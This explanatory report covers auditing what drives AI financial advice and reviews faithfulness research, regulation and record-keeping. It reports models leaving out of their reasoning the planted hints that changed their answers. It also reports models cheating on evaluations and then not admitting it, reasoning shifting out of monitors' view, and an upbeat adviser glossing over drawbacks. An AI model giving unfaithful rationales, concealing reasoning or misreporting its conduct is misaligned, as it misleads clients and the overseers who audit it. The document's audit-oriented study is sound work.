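# Auditing what drives AI financial recommendations

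## What does it mean to check the reasons behind an AI recommendation?

An AI financial adviser is software that takes in a person's circumstances and returns a recommendation about money, usually with an explanation. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Earlier automated services, called robo-advisers, mostly sorted clients into portfolios using rules that the firm had written and could review. A language model provides no such list of rules. It writes the recommendation and the explanation by the same process, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation names what influenced the recommendation. Checking the reasons means finding out, by experiment or inspection, what did influence it, and comparing that with the explanation the client received.

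A hypothetical client plans to retire in four years and gave a cautious answer to the risk question on the intake form. An AI adviser recommends holding 28% of the client's savings in shares "because you retire in four years". This explanation sounds sensible and may be true, but the cautious answer alone could have produced the 28%, and so could several things the client never sees.

### Where the 28% can come from

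The term *deployed adviser* covers the whole system the client deals with: the language model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the product menu and the filters on its output.

Checking the reasons behind a recommendation starts with the facts about the client. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple AI adviser built for a laboratory study with 64 participants. The model interviewed each participant until it had covered a set list of investment preferences, then condensed the answers into a profile of short sentences. That profile went into the prompt (the text that the model receives) with share prices, a business summary and an earnings-call transcript. If the interview step turns the example client's hesitant answer into "wants no risk", the model receives that sentence instead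 of the original answer. In the study, an adviser working from a poor profile had little effect or even steered people towards unsuitable shares.

AI advice can depend on more than the financial facts in a client's request. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice and ran them through OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When requests mentioned economic uncertainty, the model advised saving more and holding fewer shares. Adding a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests also changed the recommended shareholding. ChatGPT can also store "financial memories", according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), so a remark about a loan from one's parents can affect an answer in a later conversation, months afterward.

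The firm also writes instructions for the AI that the client does not see. Takayanagi and colleagues gave two versions of their adviser the same task but different personalities, one extroverted and one conscientious. Participants preferred the extroverted version, although it gave worse advice. The researchers judged the advice by how closely each participant's ranking of the shares matched an expert's.

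Retrieved pages matter in much the same way. Computer Weekly's *OCBC rolls out AI avatars for wealth management* describes how fixed guardrails make the Singapore bank's AI avatars draw recommendations only from the bank's own research. If OCBC's analysts changed their view of shares, the advice to a client could change even if the client's circumstances stayed the same.

The menu of products a firm offers also affects its recommendations, and it is easy to overlook. DBS, another Singapore bank, offers more than 700 funds on its wealth platform but highlights 17 that its investment office chose, according to The Business Times' *With AI and human advice, DBS helps Singaporeans invest with confidence*. Suppose the example client's firm sells only three ready-made portfolios, and the middle one holds 28% in shares. Then the 28% comes from the menu, whatever role the retirement date played in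 choosing among the three. Menus can also reflect what earns the firm money. Clients of the US investing platform M1 must hold an account with its affiliated broker to get its AI advice, which M1 (2026) discloses to them as a conflict of interest.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can influence its recommendations. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models a standard seven-question investor questionnaire 100 times each, describing the client only as "an individual investor". GPT-4o averaged 24.7 on risk tolerance, Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.0 and Llama 3.1 19.7. When the prompt described a risk-averse person instead, the averages fell to 11.4, 9.7 and 9.0. These are 2024 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the result suggests that a model's default risk tolerance matters most when the prompt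 includes little about the client, and that a firm that switches models may change its advice unintentionally.

Output filters come last. They are software that blocks or edits the model's draft before the client sees it. A filter might cut the recommended shareholding for every cautious client to 28%. If the model had drafted 40% and explained that figure, the client would see 28% beside an explanation written for 40%.

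### Drivers

A *driver* is anything in the input or the system that would change the recommendation if it were different. To test whether the example client's retirement date is a driver, an auditor runs the case again with retirement fourteen years away and everything else the same. The original and altered inputs form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning that they differ in one chosen respect. If the 28% changes, the retirement date is a driver.

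To apply this definition, an auditor has to specify how different the changed fact is, since moving retirement from four years away to five may not affect the recommendation, while moving it to twenty changes it a great deal. The adviser may also give a different figure when nothing has changed. In the questionnaire experiment by Cho and colleagues, Gemini answered almost identically every time, while GPT-4o's answers varied noticeably. An auditor therefore has to repeat the unchanged case first to measure this variation, called the *noise floor*, because a smaller shift is not evidence that the changed fact drives the recommendation.

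An auditor who varies one detail at a time can also miss what drives a recommendation. Suppose an adviser gives 28% to anyone who is cautious or close to retirement, and a client is both. Changing only the retirement date leaves the figure at 28% because the client is still cautious, and changing only the cautious answer leaves it there because retirement is still close. The auditor would conclude that neither detail matters, when together they determine the recommendation and changing both would show it.

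A driver of an AI recommendation is something that helps cause it, but it may be a terrible reason for the recommendation. For example, a gender label or the order in which a form lists its options can affect what the AI recommends.

An *internal driver* is a driver as the model represents and uses it in its computation. The same client detail can work through different internal drivers. For example, the model might represent four years to retirement as a short time for investments to recover, or as a sign that the client is old. Either would make the recommendation respond to the retirement date. A test on ordinary clients could not separate the two, because clients near retirement are usually old, but a test on a 40-year-old who plans to stop work in four years might. Researchers can also examine the model's internals. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation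 patching, which copies intermediate values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it would miss a filter's 28% cap because the cap acts after the model has finished.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

A recommendation's *rationale* is the explanation that comes with it. A rationale is *faithful* if it names the drivers of the recommendation and gives them their true weight. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing.

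In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness, meaning whether it gives the model's actual reasons. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If a panel of experienced advisers approves of "because you retire in four years", their approval therefore shows that this is a plausible reason for holding fewer shares, but not whether the model based its recommendation on it.

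Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. This suits financial advice. A rationale that gives only the client's retirement date is incomplete but fairly faithful if the date accounts for most of the 28% and the cautious answer for a little, but it is misleading if the cautious answer accounts for most of it.

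That definition covers only the model's reasoning, which is too narrow for a deployed adviser. When the filter cuts 40% to 28%, the rationale might describe the model's reasoning perfectly and still leave out why the client received 28%.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, found no agreed measure of it for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as open, because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results can vary with the task and the model. However, an auditor can check one kind of self-explanation that Agarwal and colleagues include, the "what-if" statement, such as "had you been retiring in fourteen years, I would have suggested more shares". This statement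 predicts what the model would recommend in a different case, so the auditor can run that case and see whether the prediction is correct.

A plausible rationale can also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* compared several models on two sets of language tasks and found that models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful explanations too, though the sample was small and another language model graded the plausibility. Even if the correlation across models were strong, a firm could not use it to determine whether the rationale for one client's recommendation is faithful.

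Whether the advice is good is a separate question. The law generally requires advice to be suitable, meaning that it fits the client's goals, circumstances and attitude to risk. For a cautious person four years from retirement, 28% in shares may be suitable. But if only the cautious answer moved the figure, the rationale is unfaithful. The harm comes later, when the client decides to work another ten years, expects the advice to change, and gets 28% again. A faithful rationale can also accompany dreadful advice. An adviser could tell the same client to put 90% into shares "because you said you regret missing last year's rally", and that remark could be what moved the recommendation. A firm therefore has to test faithfulness and suitability separately.

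### What each check would ask about the client

| Kind of check | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|
| Feature-level audit, which varies client details | How far does the 28% move if retirement is fourteen years away, or if the risk answer is bold? |
| Comparison of stated with measured reasons | Does the retirement date, the only reason in the rationale, account for most of that movement? |
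| Prompt-invariance test, which varies only wording or order | Does the client still get 28% after putting the same facts in other words? |
| Search for unmentioned drivers | Does the client's gender, or a fund that pays the firm more, shift the figure without appearing in the rationale? |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Does the computation treat the four years as an investment horizon or as a sign of age? |
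| Logging and replay | Can staff run the case again with the same instructions, documents and model version? |

### Who gives AI advice, and who can test it

About half of US and UK adults use language models for financial guidance, according to 2025 surveys cited by Choukhmane and colleagues. The advice reaches them in three main forms, and how many of the checks in this table a firm can carry out depends heavily on the form.

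Some institutions run their own assistants. M1 launched M1 Advisor in October 2026. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that no employee reviews individual accounts. The service uses models from providers that include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. M1 has added its own knowledge base, a feed of live account data, and compliance rules on what the system can recommend. The service gives personalised recommendations, but the client makes every final decision. By contrast, DBS's assistant explains and educates, and sends anyone who wants a personal recommendation to a human. In April 2026, the British bank Lloyds began piloting a tool that offers "guidance" rather than advice, according to Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact*.

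Other firms let clients connect an outside model to their accounts. Scalable Capital (2026), a German bank, opened its platform in August to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. In the United States, PYMNTS found that Robinhood confines the AI to a separate account, while Public built its own agent. Interactive Brokers now offers eligible clients autonomous trading (*AI That Understands Your Portfolio*), in which the connected model places orders using cash set aside for that purpose, without approval for each one.

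The third form is the general chatbot. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, and since May 2026 some US subscribers have been able to link their bank and investment accounts to it. Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot, unlike a registered adviser, has no fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest.

A firm with an in-house assistant can test nearly everything that drives its recommendations. Its staff can change the client facts, the instructions, the documents, the menu and the filters one at a time, and record every run. If the firm rents the model, though, it usually can't examine the internals, which stay with the provider. Cohen reported that M1 already evaluates each new model version for accuracy, suitability and compliance. Those evaluations assess the answer, so an adviser could score well on all three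 while giving reasons that didn't drive its recommendations.

A broker that lets clients connect outside models can verify much less. It can check the account data it sends out and the orders that come back. It could also connect ChatGPT to a dummy account and try the example client's case, but the real client's assistant may have stored memories, personal instructions and links to other services that the broker cannot see. Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* tells clients that the bank does not review or monitor their AI agent, and Interactive Brokers does not review what connected models produce either.

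Only the provider of a general chatbot can test everything that shapes its advice. Outsiders can vary their prompts, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, which is enough to measure how client details and wording change the advice. But they cannot remove a hidden instruction to see its effect, or rerun another user's conversation with that user's memories in place.

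## Why is a fluent explanation weak evidence of what drove the advice?

An older robo-adviser follows fixed rules, so a firm can produce a true explanation of its advice almost automatically. If the formula for a client's risk score gives the investment horizon a certain weight, software can read that weight and display it. A language model writes a rationale the same way it writes any other text, by generating one token (a word or part of a word) after another, each a likely continuation of what came before.

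### How a model writes a rationale

Suppose the adviser in the running example first recommends holding 28% in shares. The model then continues from that text, adding "because you retire in four years". Its training text contains plenty of advice to hold fewer shares as retirement approaches, so this is a likely continuation whether or not the retirement date affected the figure. No step goes back to the computation behind the 28% to find and report what mattered. The explanation can still be right, since the model generates both the recommendation and the explanation from the same client details.

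Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) formally describes this as two steps, in which the model generates a reasoning text *c* from a prompt *x* and then generates the answer from both *x* and *c*. The client's details can therefore affect the recommendation through the reasoning text or directly, because the prompt is still part of the input when the model generates the answer. The example client's cautious answer on the intake form could directly lower the recommended shareholding without appearing anywhere in the reasoning.

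Written reasoning can influence a recommendation only if it comes first. Even when it does influence the recommendation, it may omit the factor that mattered most.

### The rationale, the reasoning text and the summary

Up to three texts can look like the model's reasons. The first is the rationale that the client reads. The second is the reasoning text, or chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer and which clients often never see. Some providers also offer a model-written summary of the reasoning text.

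For the example client, the reasoning text might include the cautious answer, the fact that the firm sells only three portfolios, and the choice of the middle one. The summary might be "weighed the client's risk profile and horizon", and the rationale might give only the four years to retirement. All three read well, but the summary leaves out the three-portfolio limit, and the rationale also leaves out the cautious answer.

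How much of a model's reasoning a firm can see depends on the provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls available to users of AI models, found that Anthropic could return the full reasoning text or a summary, although some models, including Fable and Mythos, returned neither by default. OpenAI returned only summaries, with a count of the reasoning tokens. Google displayed the model's thinking in its developer console. A compliance officer who asks for "the model's reasoning" may therefore receive a summary, so any copy the firm stores needs a label showing whether it is the full text or a summary.

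### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers have measured how much a model's written reasoning leaves out by adding a hint to the prompt that can change its answer. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the model's choice. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they infer that the hint influenced its answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

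*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the founding study, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not omitting it for lack of space.

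Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them by the main scoring method. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

The large apparent improvement on Chen's results comes partly from the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in Chen's, and Young attributes the gap partly to using more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second scoring method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave 82.6% overall. A bank can't take a single disclosure rate from these experiments and apply it to its own adviser.

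The differences between hints are more useful. The reasoning was least likely to mention a claim that the model had given a certain answer "in a previous conversation", acknowledging it in only 35.5% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The next lowest rate was 53.9%, for the professor's opinion. The rate for hints that purported to come from unauthorised access to the answer key was 79.4%. Financial advisers often receive material like the first two hints. A stored memory of last year's advice resembles the claim about a previous conversation, and a client who writes "my brother-in-law works at a bank and says 60% in shares" has supplied something close to the professor's opinion. The hints were tested on exam questions, so the resemblance is only a reason to test for such influences in advice.

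Young also compared the reasoning with the answer that a user would see. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were told to select one option, so some answers may have been too short to mention the hint, and a financial rationale has more room. Still, the gap suggests that a rationale could score poorly even when the reasoning text scores well.

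In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including commercial ones, in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2, which Choukhmane and colleagues used in their study of financial advice, and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with Young's because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

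Asking a model what it noticed also gives weak evidence. When Mehta asked models in a follow-up question whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the replies are weak support for this because a question that mentions hints encourages a yes. In a separate control, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that contained none, and the scoring recorded a reported hint 68.2% of the time. Some of those may not have been false reports, because the scoring searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would also match "I notice no hints".

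Models can also fail to admit wrongdoing when asked directly. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about rules they had just broken in tests. The models identified their own conduct as wrong less than half the time. So if a firm asks its AI adviser whether a client's gender affected the advice, it can't rely on either a yes or a no.

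### Does a missing hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers have read too much into these experiments. They argue that a short text cannot describe everything in a large computation, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They ran the hint test on three small models. The test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful, and they then examined those texts.

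In one check, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. The researchers also had the models generate many reasoning texts for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely helped.

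This is a good argument against dismissing reasoning texts as decoration, but it helps much less with the rationale given to a client. The client receives one explanation, not 16, and wants to know what would change the advice. If the cautious answer moved the shareholding from 40% to 28% and the rationale mentions only retirement, the client doesn't learn that a bolder answer would have produced a different portfolio, even if the omission is called "incompleteness". Leaving out the main driver of financial advice is a serious fault, whatever caused it.

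### Models can now do more without writing it down

The planted-hint experiments all depend on the model writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, but that researchers worry this advantage may be lost as training changes or models are scaled further.

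In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same work, describes models solving harder mathematics problems than before without writing out their working. The Russian business publication Инк reports a similar finding from OpenAI researchers, who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers attribute the change partly to greater ability, and partly to model design, training methods and pressure to reduce the computing costs of long reasoning.

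None of this work concerns financial advice. But choosing a client's shareholding from a dozen facts is probably much easier than solving a hard mathematics problem, so a current model may need little or no written reasoning to do it. Any reasoning it does write could then contribute less to the figure it reaches. A firm that found its AI adviser's written reasoning informative would have to check again after moving to a new model.

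### Can clients tell good advice from bad?

Indirect evidence from clients suggests that people may not notice when an explanation omits what drove the advice.

In the laboratory study by Takayanagi and colleagues, each participant played an investor described in a short narrative, such as a conservative saver who wanted steady dividends. After the interview stage, the participant discussed four companies with the AI adviser in separate conversations, then ranked the companies as investments and rated the adviser on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the expert's with a correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

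Each participant tried two versions of the adviser. In one half of the study, with 29 usable participants, only one version received the client's profile. In the other half, with 31, both versions received it but had different personalities.

| Version of the adviser | Agreement with the expert | Overall satisfaction | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the client's profile | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
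| With the client's profile | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

Satisfaction did not correspond to the quality of the advice. It was slightly higher for the better adviser in the first pair and slightly lower in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The preference for the extroverted adviser was statistically significant only in participants' intention to use it. Among participants whose interviews had gone well with both personalities, emotional trust was also higher for the extrovert, at 5.24 against 4.71.

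The extroverted adviser's wording is a likely reason. It used more positive language and expressed uncertainty less often. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that it emphasized an investment's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful.

The study was small, so the gap in guidance between the two personalities could be partly chance. The participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and they rated whole conversations rather than particular explanations. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is old and small. This is a serious limitation for judging how well AI can advise, but it matters less for the finding that inexperienced investors in the study mostly could not judge advice by how it read.

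*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a much larger trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser. The firm gives each client a risk score from 2 to 10 after a questionnaire. A score of 2 means a portfolio with 15% in shares, and 10 means all shares. Over 105 days, the firm randomly assigned clients to see either the score alone or the score with a bar chart of its drivers, which included investment horizon, need for ready cash, attitude to risk and financial capacity. The researchers analysed the 4,645 contracts that clients then signed.

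The explanation did not make clients more willing to follow the recommendation, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the explanatory chart and 54.63% without it, a difference well within chance. Acceptance was associated with the device and the client's experience. The odds were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Of the 2,093 contracts in which the client chose a different score, 1,645 moved to a riskier one. Many went straight to the all-share portfolio, and the researchers suspect that these clients had decided before they saw any recommendation.

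The robo-adviser used a fixed scoring rule and the chart came directly from it, so this explanation was true, which a language model's rationale may not be. But the chart showed the average pattern for everyone with the same score, so a client who scored 9 learned what a typical client with that score looks like, not which of their own answers had produced it. A more personal explanation might have had more effect.

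In the trial, clients accepted the advice equally often with a true explanation and with none. A steady acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a firm's explanations are working, and it would be a poor way to detect that they had stopped being true. The trial did not include a false explanation, so it cannot show that clients would accept one just as readily.

### What a reviewer can catch by reading

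Professional reviewers know more than clients and can catch many problems by comparing a rationale with the client's file. For example, they can see the error if retirement is fourteen years away in the rationale but four in the file. They can also spot contradictions, such as a promise to "keep your risk low" above a portfolio with 90% in shares, or an explanation written for 40% beside a figure that an output filter has cut to 28%. They can look up a fund's charges, and they can object to a bad reason that is stated openly, such as the client's regret at missing last year's rally.

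These checks are worth doing, and they can prevent real losses. But they work only on what the text contains.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann made 270 requests to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for portfolios for investors of different ages and appetites for risk. The recommendations came with plausible explanations. One justified Procter & Gamble as a stable company with a long record of paying dividends, and a reviewer who checked that would find it accurate. Yet the portfolios had over 93% of their shares in US companies, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks the world market. The main tests used models as old as GPT-3.5, so the size of that tilt is out of date, but reviewers still face the same problem. Each explanation can be accurate about its own investment while none accounts for the pattern across them. The researchers found the pattern by adding up the holdings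 and comparing them with a benchmark.

An omitted driver is even harder to detect, because it may leave no trace in the file. Suppose two advisers both give the example client 28% in shares "because you retire in four years". One responds to the retirement date, while the other responds only to the cautious answer on the form and would give the same 28% to a cautious 30-year-old. Their files for this client are identical, so even an expert reviewer could not tell them apart. The same is true if the second adviser favours the portfolio because it earns the firm more. Mentioning both retirement and caution in the rationale doesn't help, since a reader still cannot see which of them influenced the advice more.

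A reviewer is more likely to find what drove the advice by also reading the model's reasoning text, where the provider supplies it. If that text mentions the firm's margin on a fund, the reviewer has a lead that the polished rationale might have left out. If it doesn't, the margin may still have mattered. To score a rationale, the reviewer needs to compare it with a measurement of what drove the advice, and none of these texts provides one.

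## What do regulators expect firms to explain and to keep?

Financial law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom requires a firm's advice to fit the client, whether a person or a language model produced it. The law also requires firms to keep records and, in some cases, to give a written reason for the advice. None of the main rules expressly requires a firm to show that the reason it gave is what led to the recommendation, although several come close.

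### The EU requires a written reason

Article 25 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the EU's main investment law, sets the rules on suitability. Before giving advice, a firm must learn the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance. It can then recommend only what suits that client. Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the detail, adds that automating the process does not reduce the firm's responsibility.

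Retail clients also receive a suitability report, normally before the trade. It outlines the advice and explains how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including the length of the investment and the client's knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. For the example client, "because you retire in four years" would not be enough. The report would also have to address the client's cautious answer and how much they could afford to lose.

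This duty requires the report to explain why 28% in shares suits the client, not how the model arrived at 28%. A language model can easily write a paragraph that covers every required heading, and each statement in it may be true even if only the cautious answer affected the figure. The headings may make an unfaithful rationale harder to notice, because they lead the model to mention all the usual client facts whether or not it used them.

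Article 24 of MiFID II requires information for clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. If a firm tells a client in a report that it arrived at 28% because of the retirement date, but the date had no effect, the client could argue that the report was misleading even though the advice was suitable.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, comes closer to asking how the system decides. Under its suitability guidelines, a firm's records should show why it gave a piece of advice. For automated advice, firms should also document the purpose, scope and design of the algorithms, with decision trees or decision rules where relevant. An old robo-adviser has a decision tree that its owner can hand over, but a language model does not. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA asked firms to record their AI's decision-making processes,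 data sources and algorithms, and any later changes. Firms would still have to work out for themselves which tests reveal the client facts that a language model used.

### The US asks what the firm reasonably believed

An investment adviser in the United States owes clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, said this duty requires the adviser to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable belief that the advice is in the client's best interest. A separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, has applied to brokers since June 2020. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular retail customer's best interest, given their investment profile.

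Neither standard requires a written reason for every recommendation. When the SEC adopted the brokers' rule, it encouraged firms to choose which recommendations to document based on risk. But both standards require firms to disclose conflicts of interest, as M1 does for its affiliated broker.

Both standards depend on what the firm reasonably believed when it gave the advice, so a profit does not make bad advice compliant. If a firm's staff believe the advice is sound because they have read a language model's explanations, their belief rests on weak evidence. Tests would be better evidence, but neither standard lists which tests to run. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients what the algorithm does and describe its assumptions and limits.

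### The UK asks for good outcomes

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers products, price, customer support and whether customers understand what the firm tells them. The UK also kept the suitability rules it inherited from the EU. In June 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, ruled out new regulations for AI. It said it would rely on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable.

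Firms had asked what those rules meant in practice, and in October the FCA published examples in *AI in financial services* (2026). The document contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA document applies to AI that a firm builds, buys, embeds in another system or gives to staff to support their decisions.

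The FCA says consumers should know when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. It accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The regulator criticised firms that gave technical explanations nobody could follow, and firms that explained how a model worked without showing that outcomes were good.

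But the FCA also wants decisions to be explainable. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) lists explainability among the good practices, along with testing outcomes for different kinds of consumers and monitoring those outcomes after launch. A firm could meet this expectation by giving a sensible justification for the example client's 28%, or by measuring and reporting what moved the figure. Giving a justification is cheaper, and the FCA's emphasis on outcomes gives firms little reason to attempt the measurement.

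Some of the FCA's criticisms apply directly to AI advice. Some firms lacked a structured approach to testing, which left gaps in their documentation and made their AI hard to audit. Others accepted vendors' assurances without checking them. One firm had to redesign a product when the underlying model was retired. The FCA also warned that human review can give false reassurance if it becomes a box-ticking exercise.

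The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* studied how consumers judge an algorithm's lending decisions. More detail about the algorithm made people more confident in their judgements but made those judgements worse on average, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AI's role in credit decisions*. The FCA's researchers concluded that firms should test what people decide after reading an explanation, instead of relying on what they say about it. An explanation could pass such a test and still misstate what drove the algorithm's decision.

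The examples followed a wider review commissioned by the FCA's board, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which drew on 140 written submissions. The review judged the regulatory framework sound and found that firms wanted clarity about the existing rules more than changes to them. It also warned that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

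Mills sorts AI by what remains for the human to do. At one stage, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. Most of the AI advisers discussed so far work this way. At the most autonomous stage, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the human watches the results. Interactive Brokers' autonomous trading is close to this. The client may then never see the reasons for a trade before it happens, so a rule that relies on explaining advice beforehand would protect them less.

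General chatbots are a larger regulatory gap. Mills found that around 26% of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advice. Few realise that the formal routes to redress won't apply. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that tools giving general information rather than individual recommendations fall outside regulation. Rathi thought this boundary might eventually have to move but left the question to Parliament. For now, the FCA is asking AI providers for clear disclaimers.

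The table sets out what each regime demands.

| Regime | Result for the client | Reason given to the client | Record | Knowledge of how the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, MiFID II | A suitable recommendation | A written report on why the advice suits the client | Yes, including the suitability assessment | No express duty, but ESMA expects firms to document algorithms and trace why they gave advice |
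| US investment advisers | Advice in the client's best interest | No general duty to give one in writing | Written communications about advice | No express duty |
| US brokers | A recommendation in the customer's best interest | No general duty to give one in writing | Customer information and business communications | No express duty |
| UK, Consumer Duty | Good outcomes | Communications that customers can understand; separate suitability rules cover advice | Evidence that the firm monitors outcomes | No express duty, but the FCA expects explainable decisions |

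### The EU AI Act is stricter about credit than advice

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on uses it lists as high-risk. These include assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. A bank could therefore use the same language model to assess a loan applicant and to recommend a portfolio, and only the first use would be high-risk under this list.

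For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The example client would have no right under the Act to an explanation of the 28%, but MiFID II would still entitle them to a suitability report.

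These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a lender's deadline depends on the amended text of the Act. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system also covers financial chatbots and had the same original start date.

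EU data protection law can require more than the AI Act. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

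That is very close to reporting the result of a counterfactual pair. For the example client, the firm would say something like "with a bold answer to the risk question, the figure would have been 40%". But the ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It probably doesn't apply to advice that a client is free to reject, though it might apply to an AI that trades without asking.

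### Which prompts and outputs a firm has to keep

Most record-keeping rules predate language models and cover messages based on their content. US investment advisers must keep written communications about their recommendations and advice, generally for five years. Brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years, and the customer information they collect or provide under Regulation Best Interest for at least six. When a client types a question into a firm's AI adviser and receives a recommendation, these rules are likely to cover both messages. In the EU, MiFID II requires firms to keep records that let the regulator check their compliance, and to keep electronic communications about client orders for five years.

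These rules don't expressly mention the parts of a prompt that the client never sees, such as the firm's instructions and the retrieved documents. A firm that kept only the visible conversation might satisfy the rule on communications but be unable to find out where the 28% came from.

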